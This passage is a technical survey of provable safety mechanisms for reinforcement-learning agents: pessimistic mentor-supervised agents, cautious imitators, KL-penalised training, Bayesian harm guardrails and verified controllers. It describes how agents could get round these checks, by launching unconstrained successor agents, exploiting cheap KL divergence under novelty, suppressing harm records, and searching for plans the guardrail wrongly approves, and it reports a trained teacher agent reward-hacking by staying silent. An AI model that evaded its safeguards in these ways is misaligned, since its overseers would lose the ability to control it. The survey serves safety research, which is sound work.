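A world-model can agree with the true environment until step N and then give a reward of −L. No data from before step N can count against it. Its weight depends on how many bits it takes to describe N, and a few bits can describe an enormous number. The largest number that a program of k bits can specify grows like the uncomputable busy beaver function. To reduce the probability it assigns to such a penalty ever arriving to roughly 2^(−k), the agent has to run for more steps than that number. Even for k = 30, a probability of about one in a billion, this would take longer than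 any practical experiment.

The agent does not need this confidence, because its discounted objective gives distant losses almost no weight. With γ = 0.9, a permanent loss of 99 per step that starts in 100 steps lowers the present value by less than 0.003. The agent therefore only needs to expect that no negative rewards will come soon, which it learns much faster.

The reason is easiest to see for the next reward. A rival forecaster could make the same predictions as the Bayes mixture except that it rules out a negative next reward. If the mixture gives a negative reward a probability of 2% and it does not happen, the rival has given the actual outcome about 1.02 times the probability that the mixture did. These factors multiply over time. However, on average no forecaster predicts data from the true environment μ better than μ itself, and μ never gives the data more than 1/w(μ) times the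 probability that the mixture does. The probabilities that the mixture gives to a negative next reward therefore have an expected total of at most ln(1/w(μ)) over the agent's life. For a 100-bit environment this bound is 69.3, so the agent can expect at most about 3,500 steps at which that probability is 2% or more.

Predictions about the reward s steps ahead overlap, so Ebtekar and Cohen split them into s separate series and apply the same limit to each, which gives a total of s · ln(1/w(μ)). The discounted average of s is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps for γ = 0.9. The bound also includes a factor of L because a value of −1 requires a discounted probability of negative rewards of at least 1/L. Multiplying ln(1/w(μ)), 1/(1 − γ) and L gives the bound of 68,600.

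The bound grows in proportion to the horizon, so a longer horizon weakens the result. For the same agent, the bound is 686,000 with γ = 0.99 and 6.9 million with γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the agent has to resolve questions about an ever more distant future before it can act with confidence, and the bound grows without limit.

### What the handcuffs leave open

Like AIXI, this agent is incomputable, and no program can decide in general whether its value has fallen to −1. The pessimistic agent is easier to compute because its class can consist of programs with limited running time, but it is still far too slow to use. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks trained to be pessimistic could approximate their agent, but they have run no experiments. The approximation would be difficult because a network would have to assign sensible probabilities to disasters it has never seen. These probabilities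 are 2% for L = 99 and far lower for larger L, and most trained models are poorly calibrated at such low levels.

Both agents avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. If no mentor can beat a certain chess program, and a short program can recognise a win against it, a large enough L keeps the agent from being the first to win. The agent can still surpass its mentors in ways that take more than about log2(L) bits to describe, such as by making many slightly better decisions. Bolder mentors would let the agent do more, if someone could show that they were safe. An agent can also become this cautious by accident, when a badly chosen prior implies that every unfamiliar action risks disaster.

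The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentors are. In the schedule above, they may take up to 345,000 of the first million steps for learning alone. Over that many steps, a mentor with a one-in-a-million chance per step of causing the catastrophe would have a 29% chance of causing it. Mentors also do not choose the situations in which they take over. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers must study how feasible it is for a mentor to stay safe after inheriting the results of other policies' actions. The coin-flip example raises the same difficulty for the pessimistic agent.

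The Golden Handcuffs agent plans as though no mentor will ever take over, so it does not treat the override as a threat to its reward. Some proposed off-switch agents similarly plan as if nobody will press the switch. Such an agent might still learn how people react when they press it, and seek power over them to protect its reward. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own low prediction of value triggers the override, without any outside signal.

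But the agent might build a successor that has no handcuffs. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent can stop its later actions but may have no power over the successor. The corollary covers this case if a program of K(E) bits can recognise the launch of such a successor, L is large enough for that K(E), and no mentor ever launches one. The launch would be easy to recognise if the action were labelled "start a new agent". It would be much harder to recognise if the agent wrote ordinary-looking code and rented an ordinary server, as its mentors also do, and the code turned out to be an optimiser. The shortest program that could distinguish this from normal work might be very long, and each extra bit would double the required L. Ebtekar and Cohen leave preventing unsafe successors to future work.

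## Learned imitators and harm estimators as safeguards

Every design so far relies on a mentor, and the bounds allow for a lot of the mentor's time. A designer could reduce this by training a model to do part of the mentor's work, such as predicting what the mentor would do or estimating how likely an action is to cause harm. The model will sometimes be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so the system's safety depends on what happens then.

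### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that has no reward and only tries to act as its mentor would. Its model class contains hypotheses about the mentor instead of the world, and each hypothesis gives the probability of every action after any history. The imitator doesn't have to predict its environment, so the theorems allow any environment, including one that never resets. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment resets between episodes.

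At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights of its mentor-models by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the mentor acted.
2. It ranks the mentor-models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small positive number. The models it keeps form the plausible set.
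3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the plausible set gives.
4. It chooses actions with these probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the mentor to act.

Suppose one mentor-model predicts that the mentor presses the button 20% of the time and another predicts that the mentor never presses it. Each has a weight of 0.5, and α = 0.05. The lowest probabilities are 0 for pressing and 0.8 for waiting, so the imitator never presses the button, waits 80% of the time, and asks the mentor 20% of the time. If the mentor never presses, the pressing model leaves the plausible set after 14 answers, the same number that Kosoy's agent needed. This takes about 70 steps, after which the imitator waits without asking.

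### What the imitator guarantees

Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The true policy stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. As long as the true policy is in the set, bad events cannot become much more likely than they were under the mentor:

1. The imitator uses the lowest probability in the set, so it never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the mentor would.
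2. If it asks with probability p, the mentor's own choice adds at most p times the mentor's probability. The total is therefore at most 1 + p times what it would be with the mentor acting alone.
3. Over a run these factors multiply. If the asking probabilities never add up to more than 2, no event becomes more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

This argument requires that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. It also shows why the imitator must not ask too often. Cohen and colleagues prove that

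expected value of [ p(1)³ + p(2)³ + … ] ≤ s, where s = a · (24/w + 12) / α³

Here p(t) is the asking probability at step t and a is the number of actions. The asking probability therefore tends to 0, although the imitator may never stop asking. In the button example, a 99% guarantee requires α = 0.005, so s is 960 million. The implied limit on the number of questions is uninformative until the run is longer than s steps, but the imitator needs only 24 answers. Because α must shrink with w, each additional bit needed to describe the mentor multiplies s by about 16.

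For an event that has probability q in t steps under the mentor, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true policy is in the plausible set is at most

t²s / ( ln[ t²s / (27q) ] − 3 · ln ln[ 1 + t^(2/3) · s^(1/3) / (3q^(1/3)) ] )³

The bound falls below 1 only when ln(1/q) exceeds roughly t^(2/3) · s^(1/3). With s = 960 million and t = 1 trillion steps, q would have to be below 10^(−40 billion), so the bound is useless for rare accidents, such as those the mentor causes once in a million runs. If q is exactly 0, however, the bound is also 0, so a designer can use it to rule out anything the mentor would never do.

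### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The employee includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible mentor-models. A client quits after receiving strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities.

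With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. Clients wanted a recommendation in about 12,300 steps per run, so the imitator asked a question in about 4% of those steps. No client quit. At one point, the models in the plausible set gave one combination of features probabilities between 11% and 44%, and the imitator chose that combination with probability 11%.

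In this simulation, the imitator makes far fewer queries than the theoretical limit of about 2 × 10^50. But the example is easy because the model class contains the employee's exact rule and the situations keep repeating.

An exact rule for a person's behavior is hard to find, and Cohen and colleagues name this assumption and the choice of α as the main weaknesses. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, as it can with the pessimistic agent, but only if many mentor-models predict wrongly during that time.

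If the true policy is missing from the plausible set, the imitator can fail without anyone noticing. It queries the mentor only when its models disagree, so if they all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar situation, it acts with full confidence. Because it learns only from the mentor's actions, it then gets no evidence that would correct the mistake. Observers can't tell from a falling query rate whether the models have converged on the truth or on a shared error.

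### Maximising reward close to a base policy

An imitator is at best about as good as its mentor. A designer who wants more can train an agent to maximise reward while staying close to a trusted base policy, π₀. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here applied to policies instead of beliefs:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = expected value of ln[ π(actions) / π₀(actions) ], when π chooses the actions

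Here π(actions) is the probability of the whole sequence of actions under π, given the observations that make the divergence largest. An agent that always does something π₀ does 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Any agent that might do something π₀ would never do has infinite divergence.

A designer can set a limit on the divergence, or subtract a penalty of λ · KL from the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that maximises the penalised reward. It gives each possible output x a probability proportional to

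π₀(x) · exp( reward(x) / λ )

Suppose λ = 0.05, ordinary behaviour earns a reward of 0.5 and a trick earns 1. The exponential weights the trick more heavily by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the base policy uses the trick 0.1% of the time, the trained agent uses it 96% of the time. If the base policy never uses it, neither does the agent, so the safeguard depends on whether the base policy's probability of using the trick is 0 or 0.1%.

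Developers of language models commonly use a penalty of this kind, with a base policy trained to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty gives much less protection when the base policy is only a prediction of the trusted one. Suppose the mentor never presses the button, while the learned base policy presses it 1% of the time. The mentor's divergence from the base policy is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation can score very well in training. An agent that copies the base policy exactly has a divergence of 0 from it, but an infinite divergence from the mentor.

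### Why novelty makes the exploit cheap

A careful Bayesian imitator gives some probability to the agent's best plan whenever something new happens. For example, suppose the base policy is a Bayesian mixture of every computable model of the mentor, with more weight on shorter programs. Even if the mentor has always waited and always will, the base policy gives that plan some probability when a red light comes on for the first time.

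1. For every mentor-model there is a modified copy that behaves identically until the red light and then follows a reward-maximising plan.
2. The copy needs some extra code to recognise the light and find the plan. If this takes 10 bits, the copy's prior weight is 1/1,024 of the original's.
3. Before the light came on, the copy and the original gave the same probability to everything the mentor did. The ratio of their weights is therefore still 1/1,024, however much data the imitator has seen.
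4. Every mentor-model has such a copy, so together the copies hold at least 1/1,024 of the posterior weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives the entire plan at least 1/1,024 of the probability that a reward-maximising agent gives it. An agent that follows the plan has a divergence of at most ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats.

Suppose the agent plans to press the button, with 1,000 steps left and a weight of 0.9 on A. Pressing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 995 = 895.5, compared with 500 for waiting. A penalty deters the agent only if λ is above 395.5/6.9, or about 57. With 10,000 steps left, λ has to be about ten times larger, because the gain grows with time while the penalty for the switch applies only once. A limit of 0.01 nats per step does not help either, since it allows 10 nats over 1,000 steps and the switch uses only 6.9.

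In the general theorem, the divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, where

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ) + d

K(E) is again the number of bits needed to recognise the event, and K(U) is the number needed to compute the agent's objective. K(U) is small if the objective just adds up rewards. The third term is the number of bits needed to specify v, a target value just below the best achievable one, multiplied by the probability that the Bayes mixture ξ assigned to the history. The constant d covers the code for planning. None of these terms depends directly on how long the plan runs or on how safe the mentor is.

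More training data helps only by making simple events no longer new, and there are always more to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also save its budget by copying the base policy until such an event occurs. The Golden Handcuffs agent becomes cautious in novel situations because its prior gives significant weight to sudden disaster, whereas here, giving similar weight to unexpected behaviour by the mentor allows the agent more freedom.

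Total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, would be a worse constraint than KL. A 1% limit on this distance lets an agent cause a catastrophe 1% of the time even when the base policy is exactly the mentor's.

The theorem does not show that the exploit is harmful. That conclusion requires the further premise that plans with nearly maximal reward are dangerous because the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

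### The silent teacher

To test whether the effect occurs in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The base policy was the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which also played the student. After each student reply, a second, smaller model rated how positive the reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

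The researchers had trouble with the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that kept the divergence of the whole episode within a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They ran four experiments with the 10-nat budget and three with the 20-nat budget, and discarded one 10-nat agent because it had learned to collect much less reward than the others.

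The agents learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so more rewards.

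With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly answer a student with silence in even one of 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real teachers than from that of the model of them, as the theory predicts.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts:

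| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

When the researchers lengthened the episodes to 512 tokens without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell. But silent turns were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. Developers should therefore track the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

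The experiment shows, as the theory predicts, that an agent can easily push a predictive model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it does not establish that reward-maximising plans are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The behaviour was also merely rude, and neither the agent nor the base model was strong enough to test the dangerous case.

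A commenter on the LessWrong post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested measuring the divergence at several scales, for example on summaries of the text as well as on single tokens. A summary of the silent lesson would probably look odd, so this method might catch crude exploits. It would still rely on a learned model to predict which summaries are normal in a new situation.

### What the mentor might not do

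Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy. If the mentor's true policy is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the mentor. As before, α has to be well below the prior weight of the true policy.

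In the red-light example, the plausible set includes a model of a mentor who always waits. The imitator therefore gives pressing a probability of 0, and no finite budget allows the agent to press. Under the paper's principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", the cautious imitator permits only actions that every plausible mentor-model allows, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator permits any action it can't rule out.

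This uses up part of the agent's budget whenever the mentor-models disagree. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.9 at every step, even an agent that stays as close as possible to the imitator uses −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, per step, so a budget of 10 nats lasts 94 steps. The agent therefore has to be able to stop and ask the mentor.

The guarantee covers the whole period for which the designer sets the budget, but it is untested because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator in a practical system. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. If the same cautious hypothesis is missing from all the networks, the agent will stay within its budget while doing something the mentor would never do, and a developer who monitors only the measured divergence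 will not see the problem.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A different kind of safeguard leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action before the agent takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of causing harm might exceed a threshold C. Each world-model in the guardrail's class predicts both observations and the probability of harm. The paper's bounds on the probability of harm assume that the prior assigns the true world-model nonzero probability.

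Averaging the probability of harm over the world-models is not safe enough. In the button problem, where harm means entering the trap, pressing has a probability of harm of 0 in A and 1 in B, and the weighted average is 10%. A guardrail that applies C = 20% to this average lets the agent press, even if B is true. The guardrail should instead look for a world-model that is both plausible and pessimistic.

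How it should search depends on the data. Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two world-models predict the same distribution. The true world-model then eventually has the highest posterior weight and keeps it. The guardrail multiplies each world-model's weight by its probability of harm and picks the one with the highest product. Write w* and h* for the weight and harm probability of the true world-model, and w and h for those of the one it picks. The bound follows in two steps:

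1. The guardrail picked the highest product, so w · h ≥ w* · h*.
2. The true world-model has the highest weight, so w* ≥ w. Therefore h ≥ h*.

For example, suppose the true world-model has a weight of 0.7 and a harm probability of 2%, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a harm probability of 50%. Multiplying weight by harm probability gives 0.014 for the true model and 0.1 for the other, so the guardrail uses the other model's 50%, which is safely above the true 2%.

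Before the true world-model has the highest weight, the same method can fail badly. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.1 and a harm probability of 100%, while a rival has a weight of 0.9 and a harm probability of 20%. The products are 0.1 and 0.18, so the guardrail uses the rival and reports 20% for an action that is certain to cause harm. The theorem does not establish when this danger ends. It also never applies to A and B if all the data come from waiting, because both models predict the same observations in that case.

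### When the data depend on the agent

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its data are rarely independent. For the general case, Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of plausible set as the cautious imitator, but with world-models:

1. As in the proof for the pessimistic agent, the chance that the true world-model's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.
2. If α is below δ times the prior weight, the true world-model therefore stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.
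3. While it is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.

This bound holds at every step, including the first. In the button problem with B true, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. B then stays in the set, and because its harm probability of 1 is the highest, the guardrail blocks the press. If the prior weight of B were 0.001, α would have to be below 0.00005. Keeping α = 0.005 would exclude B from the start, and the guardrail would detect no risk.

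A simpler bound does not require working out the set. It divides the highest product of weight and harm probability by δ times the prior weight of the true world-model. For the button this gives 0.1/0.005 = 20, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The general bound holds for all steps at once, but it limits the harm from each action separately. The designer can define harm to include delayed effects, such as any injury within a year. But small risks from many permitted actions accumulate, so C has to be about 0.00001 to keep the total below 1% over 1,000 actions.

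### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten actions. Ten hidden binary numbers determined the average reward of each action, and all 1,024 possible combinations were equally likely. The actual rewards varied randomly around these averages. The agent had to seek reward without exceeding a threshold, which was about the average reward of the best action. If a reward exceeded it, the game exploded and the episode ended. Each episode had at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

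When α was close to 0, the general guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the world-models, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the general one with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold in this game.

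Each setting had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. With a large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A developer who checked only how often the estimate was high enough overall would miss these failures, because most actions were less dangerous.

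The experiment gives little reason to expect this method alone to produce a useful agent with a strong guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. They also need a fast way to search for cautious world-models and hope to train neural networks to do this.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies the idea to a system that makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with staying silent. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying whatever the system does, a guardrail with a fixed 5% limit would block every answer to the patient's doctor, while this one blocks only answers that make death more likely. Small increases could still add up. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.6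 would together multiply the odds of harm by about 400, so the risk also has to be measured over the whole run.

### Harm that nobody records

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a world-model that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. As with given and stored rewards, the two make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If an agent causes harm and prevents anyone from recording it, the data support the wrong world-model. Suppose the correct one gave a 99.9% probability to a harm report that never came, and the other gave it zero probability. The odds on the correct world-model then fall by a factor of 1,000. After three such incidents, none of them recorded, the odds have fallen by a factor of a billion.

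With a small enough α, both world-models are probably in the plausible set until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm in the correct world-model, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the guarantee no longer applies because the data no longer come from the world-model defined as true in the theorem.

Harm also needs a definition. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the definition to people, who describe harmful events in ordinary language, and lets the guardrail consider several interpretations of those descriptions. The paper acknowledges that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

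In practice, a neural network would only approximate the harm probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. Suppose the network wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that considers a million dangerous plans will find about 100 that pass, and if dangerous plans earn the most reward, it will choose one of them. Testing the network on plans chosen at random would show an error rate of only 0.01%.

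## Computable model classes and bounded look-ahead

A guardrail for an unrestricted agent requires a definition of harm and a way to search an enormous class for cautious world-models. Both problems are easier when the agent is a car or a robot arm. An engineer can specify which states count as harm, such as a collision, and an algorithm running on ordinary hardware can check where each action leads over a limited number of steps. Safety then depends on looking far enough ahead to avoid the harmful states, which may take far fewer steps than the algorithm counts reward over.

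### When a crash becomes unavoidable

Suppose that at each step a car raises its speed by 1, holds it or lowers it by 1, then moves forward by its new speed. Its top speed is 4 cells per step. It is travelling at speed 3, with a pedestrian 10 cells ahead, and it accelerates once before braking as hard as it can.

| Step | Action | Speed | Cells to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 10 |
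| 1 | accelerate | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | brake | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | brake | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | brake | 1 | 0 (crash) |

If the agent accelerates at step 1, it cannot avoid a crash at step 4. A planner that looks only three steps ahead does not detect this crash and may accelerate. A planner that looks four steps ahead brakes or holds its speed, because it finds that every plan that starts with accelerating leads to a crash.

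Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. The engineer names the unsafe states but does not have to list the irrecoverable ones, which would require knowing how the system behaves. Thomas and colleagues assume instead that an unsafe state always follows within some number of steps, H*, of entering an irrecoverable one. For the car, H* is 3. The assumption fails for a drug that slowly destroys an organ if no one can say how long the damage takes to appear.

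### How large the penalty must be

The agent can learn to avoid unsafe states if entering one costs enough. Thomas and colleagues change the agent's training problem so that an unsafe state lasts forever and gives a reward of −C at every step. Let H be the largest number of steps the agent can take before it is in an unsafe state, counting the fatal mistake itself. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the environment is deterministic, the required penalty follows in three steps:

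1. After a fatal mistake, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps and −C from then on. With the normalised value from the first section, this is worth (1 − γ^H)·r_max − γ^H·C.
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min.
3. The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, this becomes C > 1/γ^H − 1.

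| H | Penalty per step, γ = 0.9 | Penalty per step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 193 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 1.73 |

A far-sighted agent needs a smaller penalty because it gives more weight to the endless bad rewards after the crash. An agent with γ = 0 would ignore any such penalty because it counts only its immediate reward.

The published formula uses the exponent H*, but the correct exponent is H* + 1, because the assumption counts steps from the irrecoverable state, which the agent reaches only after its mistake. For the car with γ = 0.9, an exponent of 3 gives a minimum penalty of 0.37, so a designer might choose 0.4. If the agent earns 1 per step on the way to the crash, accelerating is worth 0.344 − 0.4 × 0.656, or about 0.08. The agent then prefers to crash if every safe plan earns 0. With the correct exponent of 4, the penalty must be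 above 0.52.

Setting the penalty well above the minimum protects against this kind of error. With γ = 0.99, twice the minimum penalty for H = 10 is enough for every H up to 19. Simulating further ahead is less simple, because a learned model's errors accumulate with each simulated step.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar penalty without a horizon in the formula. The agent receives a constant reward just below r_min from the moment it enters an irreversible state. This corresponds to H = 0 in the formula above, because the agent earns nothing extra between the mistake and the penalty. This approach requires someone or something to recognise an irreversible state on arrival, before the harm appears.

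### Imperfect predictions

So far the agent has known exactly where each action leads. Thomas and colleagues also consider a model that gives a set of possible next states for each action. They call it calibrated if the true next state is always in the set. The agent assumes the worst state in the set at every step:

pessimistic value = (1 − γ) · reward + γ · [ lowest value, over the possible next states, of the best action there ]

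If the model is calibrated, an action's pessimistic value is never higher than its true value. With a large enough penalty, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min, and therefore a pessimistic value below r_min. So if any action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. In unfamiliar states, the sets may be so large that no action reaches r_min, and the theorem then gives no safety guarantee.

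The theorem covers only deterministic environments. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random ones. They call an action irrecoverable if it leads to harm with probability at least p whatever the agent does next, and define q as the minimum probability that the harm occurs within H steps. Their penalty works only if q·γ^H is greater than p, yet they state that q cannot exceed p. These conditions cannot both hold, so the sketch provides no usable guarantee.

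In 2021 Thomas and colleagues tested a practical version on four simulated robots, where a safety violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. They used γ = 0.99, simulated ten steps at a time, and ran each method five times. Their algorithm earned at least as much reward as several safe-learning methods that had no model of the environment, with far fewer violations. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning.

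The algorithm did not eliminate violations, and the theorem did not imply that it would. The algorithm used several neural networks to predict the next state, and no one had proved that they were calibrated. It also averaged over the networks' predictions, because planning for the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore.

### Candidate models that come with proofs

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts from a finite list of candidate world-models instead of a learned model. Each candidate has four parts: equations for how the physical system moves, a control program that limits the agent's actions, a safety property such as "no collision", and a proof that the program maintains this property if the equations are right. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

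Writing a new proof for every candidate model would take a lot of work. Fulton and Platzer therefore define verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together so the new model is also proved safe. One update replaces an unknown parameter with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the equations and tightens the controller to match, and a third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Engineers would normally apply these updates before the system runs, because recomputing proofs is slow.

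While running, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It compares what just happened with each candidate's equations and removes every candidate that cannot explain it.
2. It finds the actions that the control programs of all remaining candidates allow.
3. It picks one of these actions with any reinforcement learning algorithm and learns from the reward.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its maximum braking rate is 4, 5 or 8 metres per second squared in three candidate models. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so the candidates require 50, 40 and 25 metres. The car has to keep 50 metres free ahead of it as long as all three remain. If braking fully once on an empty road slows the car at 8 metres per second squared, the other two candidates are ruled out and 25 metres is enough.

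If the list contains an accurate candidate, the system never enters an unsafe state, even if the agent does not know which candidate is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate candidate, so it stays on the list. The agent therefore takes only actions that this candidate's control program allows, and the candidate's formal proof covers all of those actions.

The control program must look one decision ahead. It doesn't need to look further, because a car that still has room to stop at its next decision can stop then. Suppose the weak-brake candidate is true, the car can change its action every half second, and there is an obstacle 55 metres ahead. A program that checks only whether the gap exceeds the 50-metre stopping distance lets the car continue at 20 metres per second. Half a second later the gap is 45 metres and the car can no longer stop in time. The car needs a gap of at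 least 60 metres to hold its speed safely until the next decision. The theorem prover would reject the faulty program before anyone used it. However, if the model assumes that decisions take half a second, the prover would not detect that the real computer sometimes takes a full second.

The theorem also assumes that at least one action is always safe under all remaining candidates. If one candidate allows only a left swerve and another only a right swerve, the agent has no permitted action, even though each candidate has a valid proof.

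Removing false candidates gives the agent more freedom, so Fulton and Platzer add a version that deliberately chooses informative actions. A false candidate is eventually removed with probability 1 if, in every state, some action is safe under all candidates and would show that it is false. The button example does not meet this condition. If the trap counts as unsafe, waiting is the only action that is safe under both A and B, so the agent waits forever, even in A.

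Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. An unknown factor, drawn at random for each of 1,000 training episodes, changed how strongly the car responded to its controls. The agent had no collisions, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204, and the agent also collected more reward. These results illustrate the theorem but don't fully test it, because the researchers made sure that the list contained the right model. They also translated the safety checks into Python by hand, so the formal proofs did not cover the exact code they ran.

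### SOOPER: exploring with a fallback policy

Few engineers can write equations for every way a robot might behave. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) instead requires a conservative policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, explores to improve on this policy and returns to it when the risk becomes too high.

SOOPER measures harm as a cost at each step and aims to keep the expected discounted cost of every episode within a budget. Before each action it adds two numbers:

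- the discounted cost so far in the episode
- a pessimistic estimate of the discounted cost of taking the proposed action and following the conservative policy from then on

SOOPER takes an action if the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost is below the budget. Otherwise, it uses a conservative policy. To compute the estimate, SOOPER simulates the future with its average prediction and adds an extra cost at each step in proportion to its uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the predicted future cost is 3 and uncertainty adds 2, the total is 9 and SOOPER takes the action. If uncertainty adds 4 instead, the total is 11 and SOOPER uses the conservative policy.

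The estimate has to cover everything that could follow the action. In the first car example, let a crash cost 100, let γ = 0.9, and let the conservative policy brake. Accelerating leads to a crash four steps later, with a discounted cost of 0.9^4 × 100, or about 66, so SOOPER does not accelerate. If the estimate covered only three steps, it would be 0 and SOOPER would accelerate. The conservative policy would brake at the next step, but too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

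### What SOOPER proves

Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. Their proof follows an episode step by step. At the start, the conservative policy meets the budget by assumption. SOOPER takes its own action only if it has checked that switching to the conservative policy afterwards would meet the budget. If it switches, the previous check already included the cost of doing so.

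The last step is sound when the outcome of an action is certain, but it can fail when outcomes are random. The previous check used the average cost over possible outcomes, and the actual outcome may be worse. Ignoring discounting, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the conservative policy costs 0 and one where it costs 18. The average is 9, so a budget of 10 allows the action. If SOOPER reaches the first state, it still has its full budget and may take another action with an expected cost of 9. The episode's expected cost is then 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 18 = 13.5, which exceeds the budget. An agent that did not use the budget left over from lucky outcomes would avoid this problem. The margin for uncertainty may also hide the problem in practice, but that margin shrinks as SOOPER learns.

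SOOPER improves its policy by training on runs simulated with its learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the conservative policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the conservative policy when it can earn more by continuing with its own. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, even if they offer little reward, because these visits improve the model's predictions and so allow the agent to show that more policies are safe.

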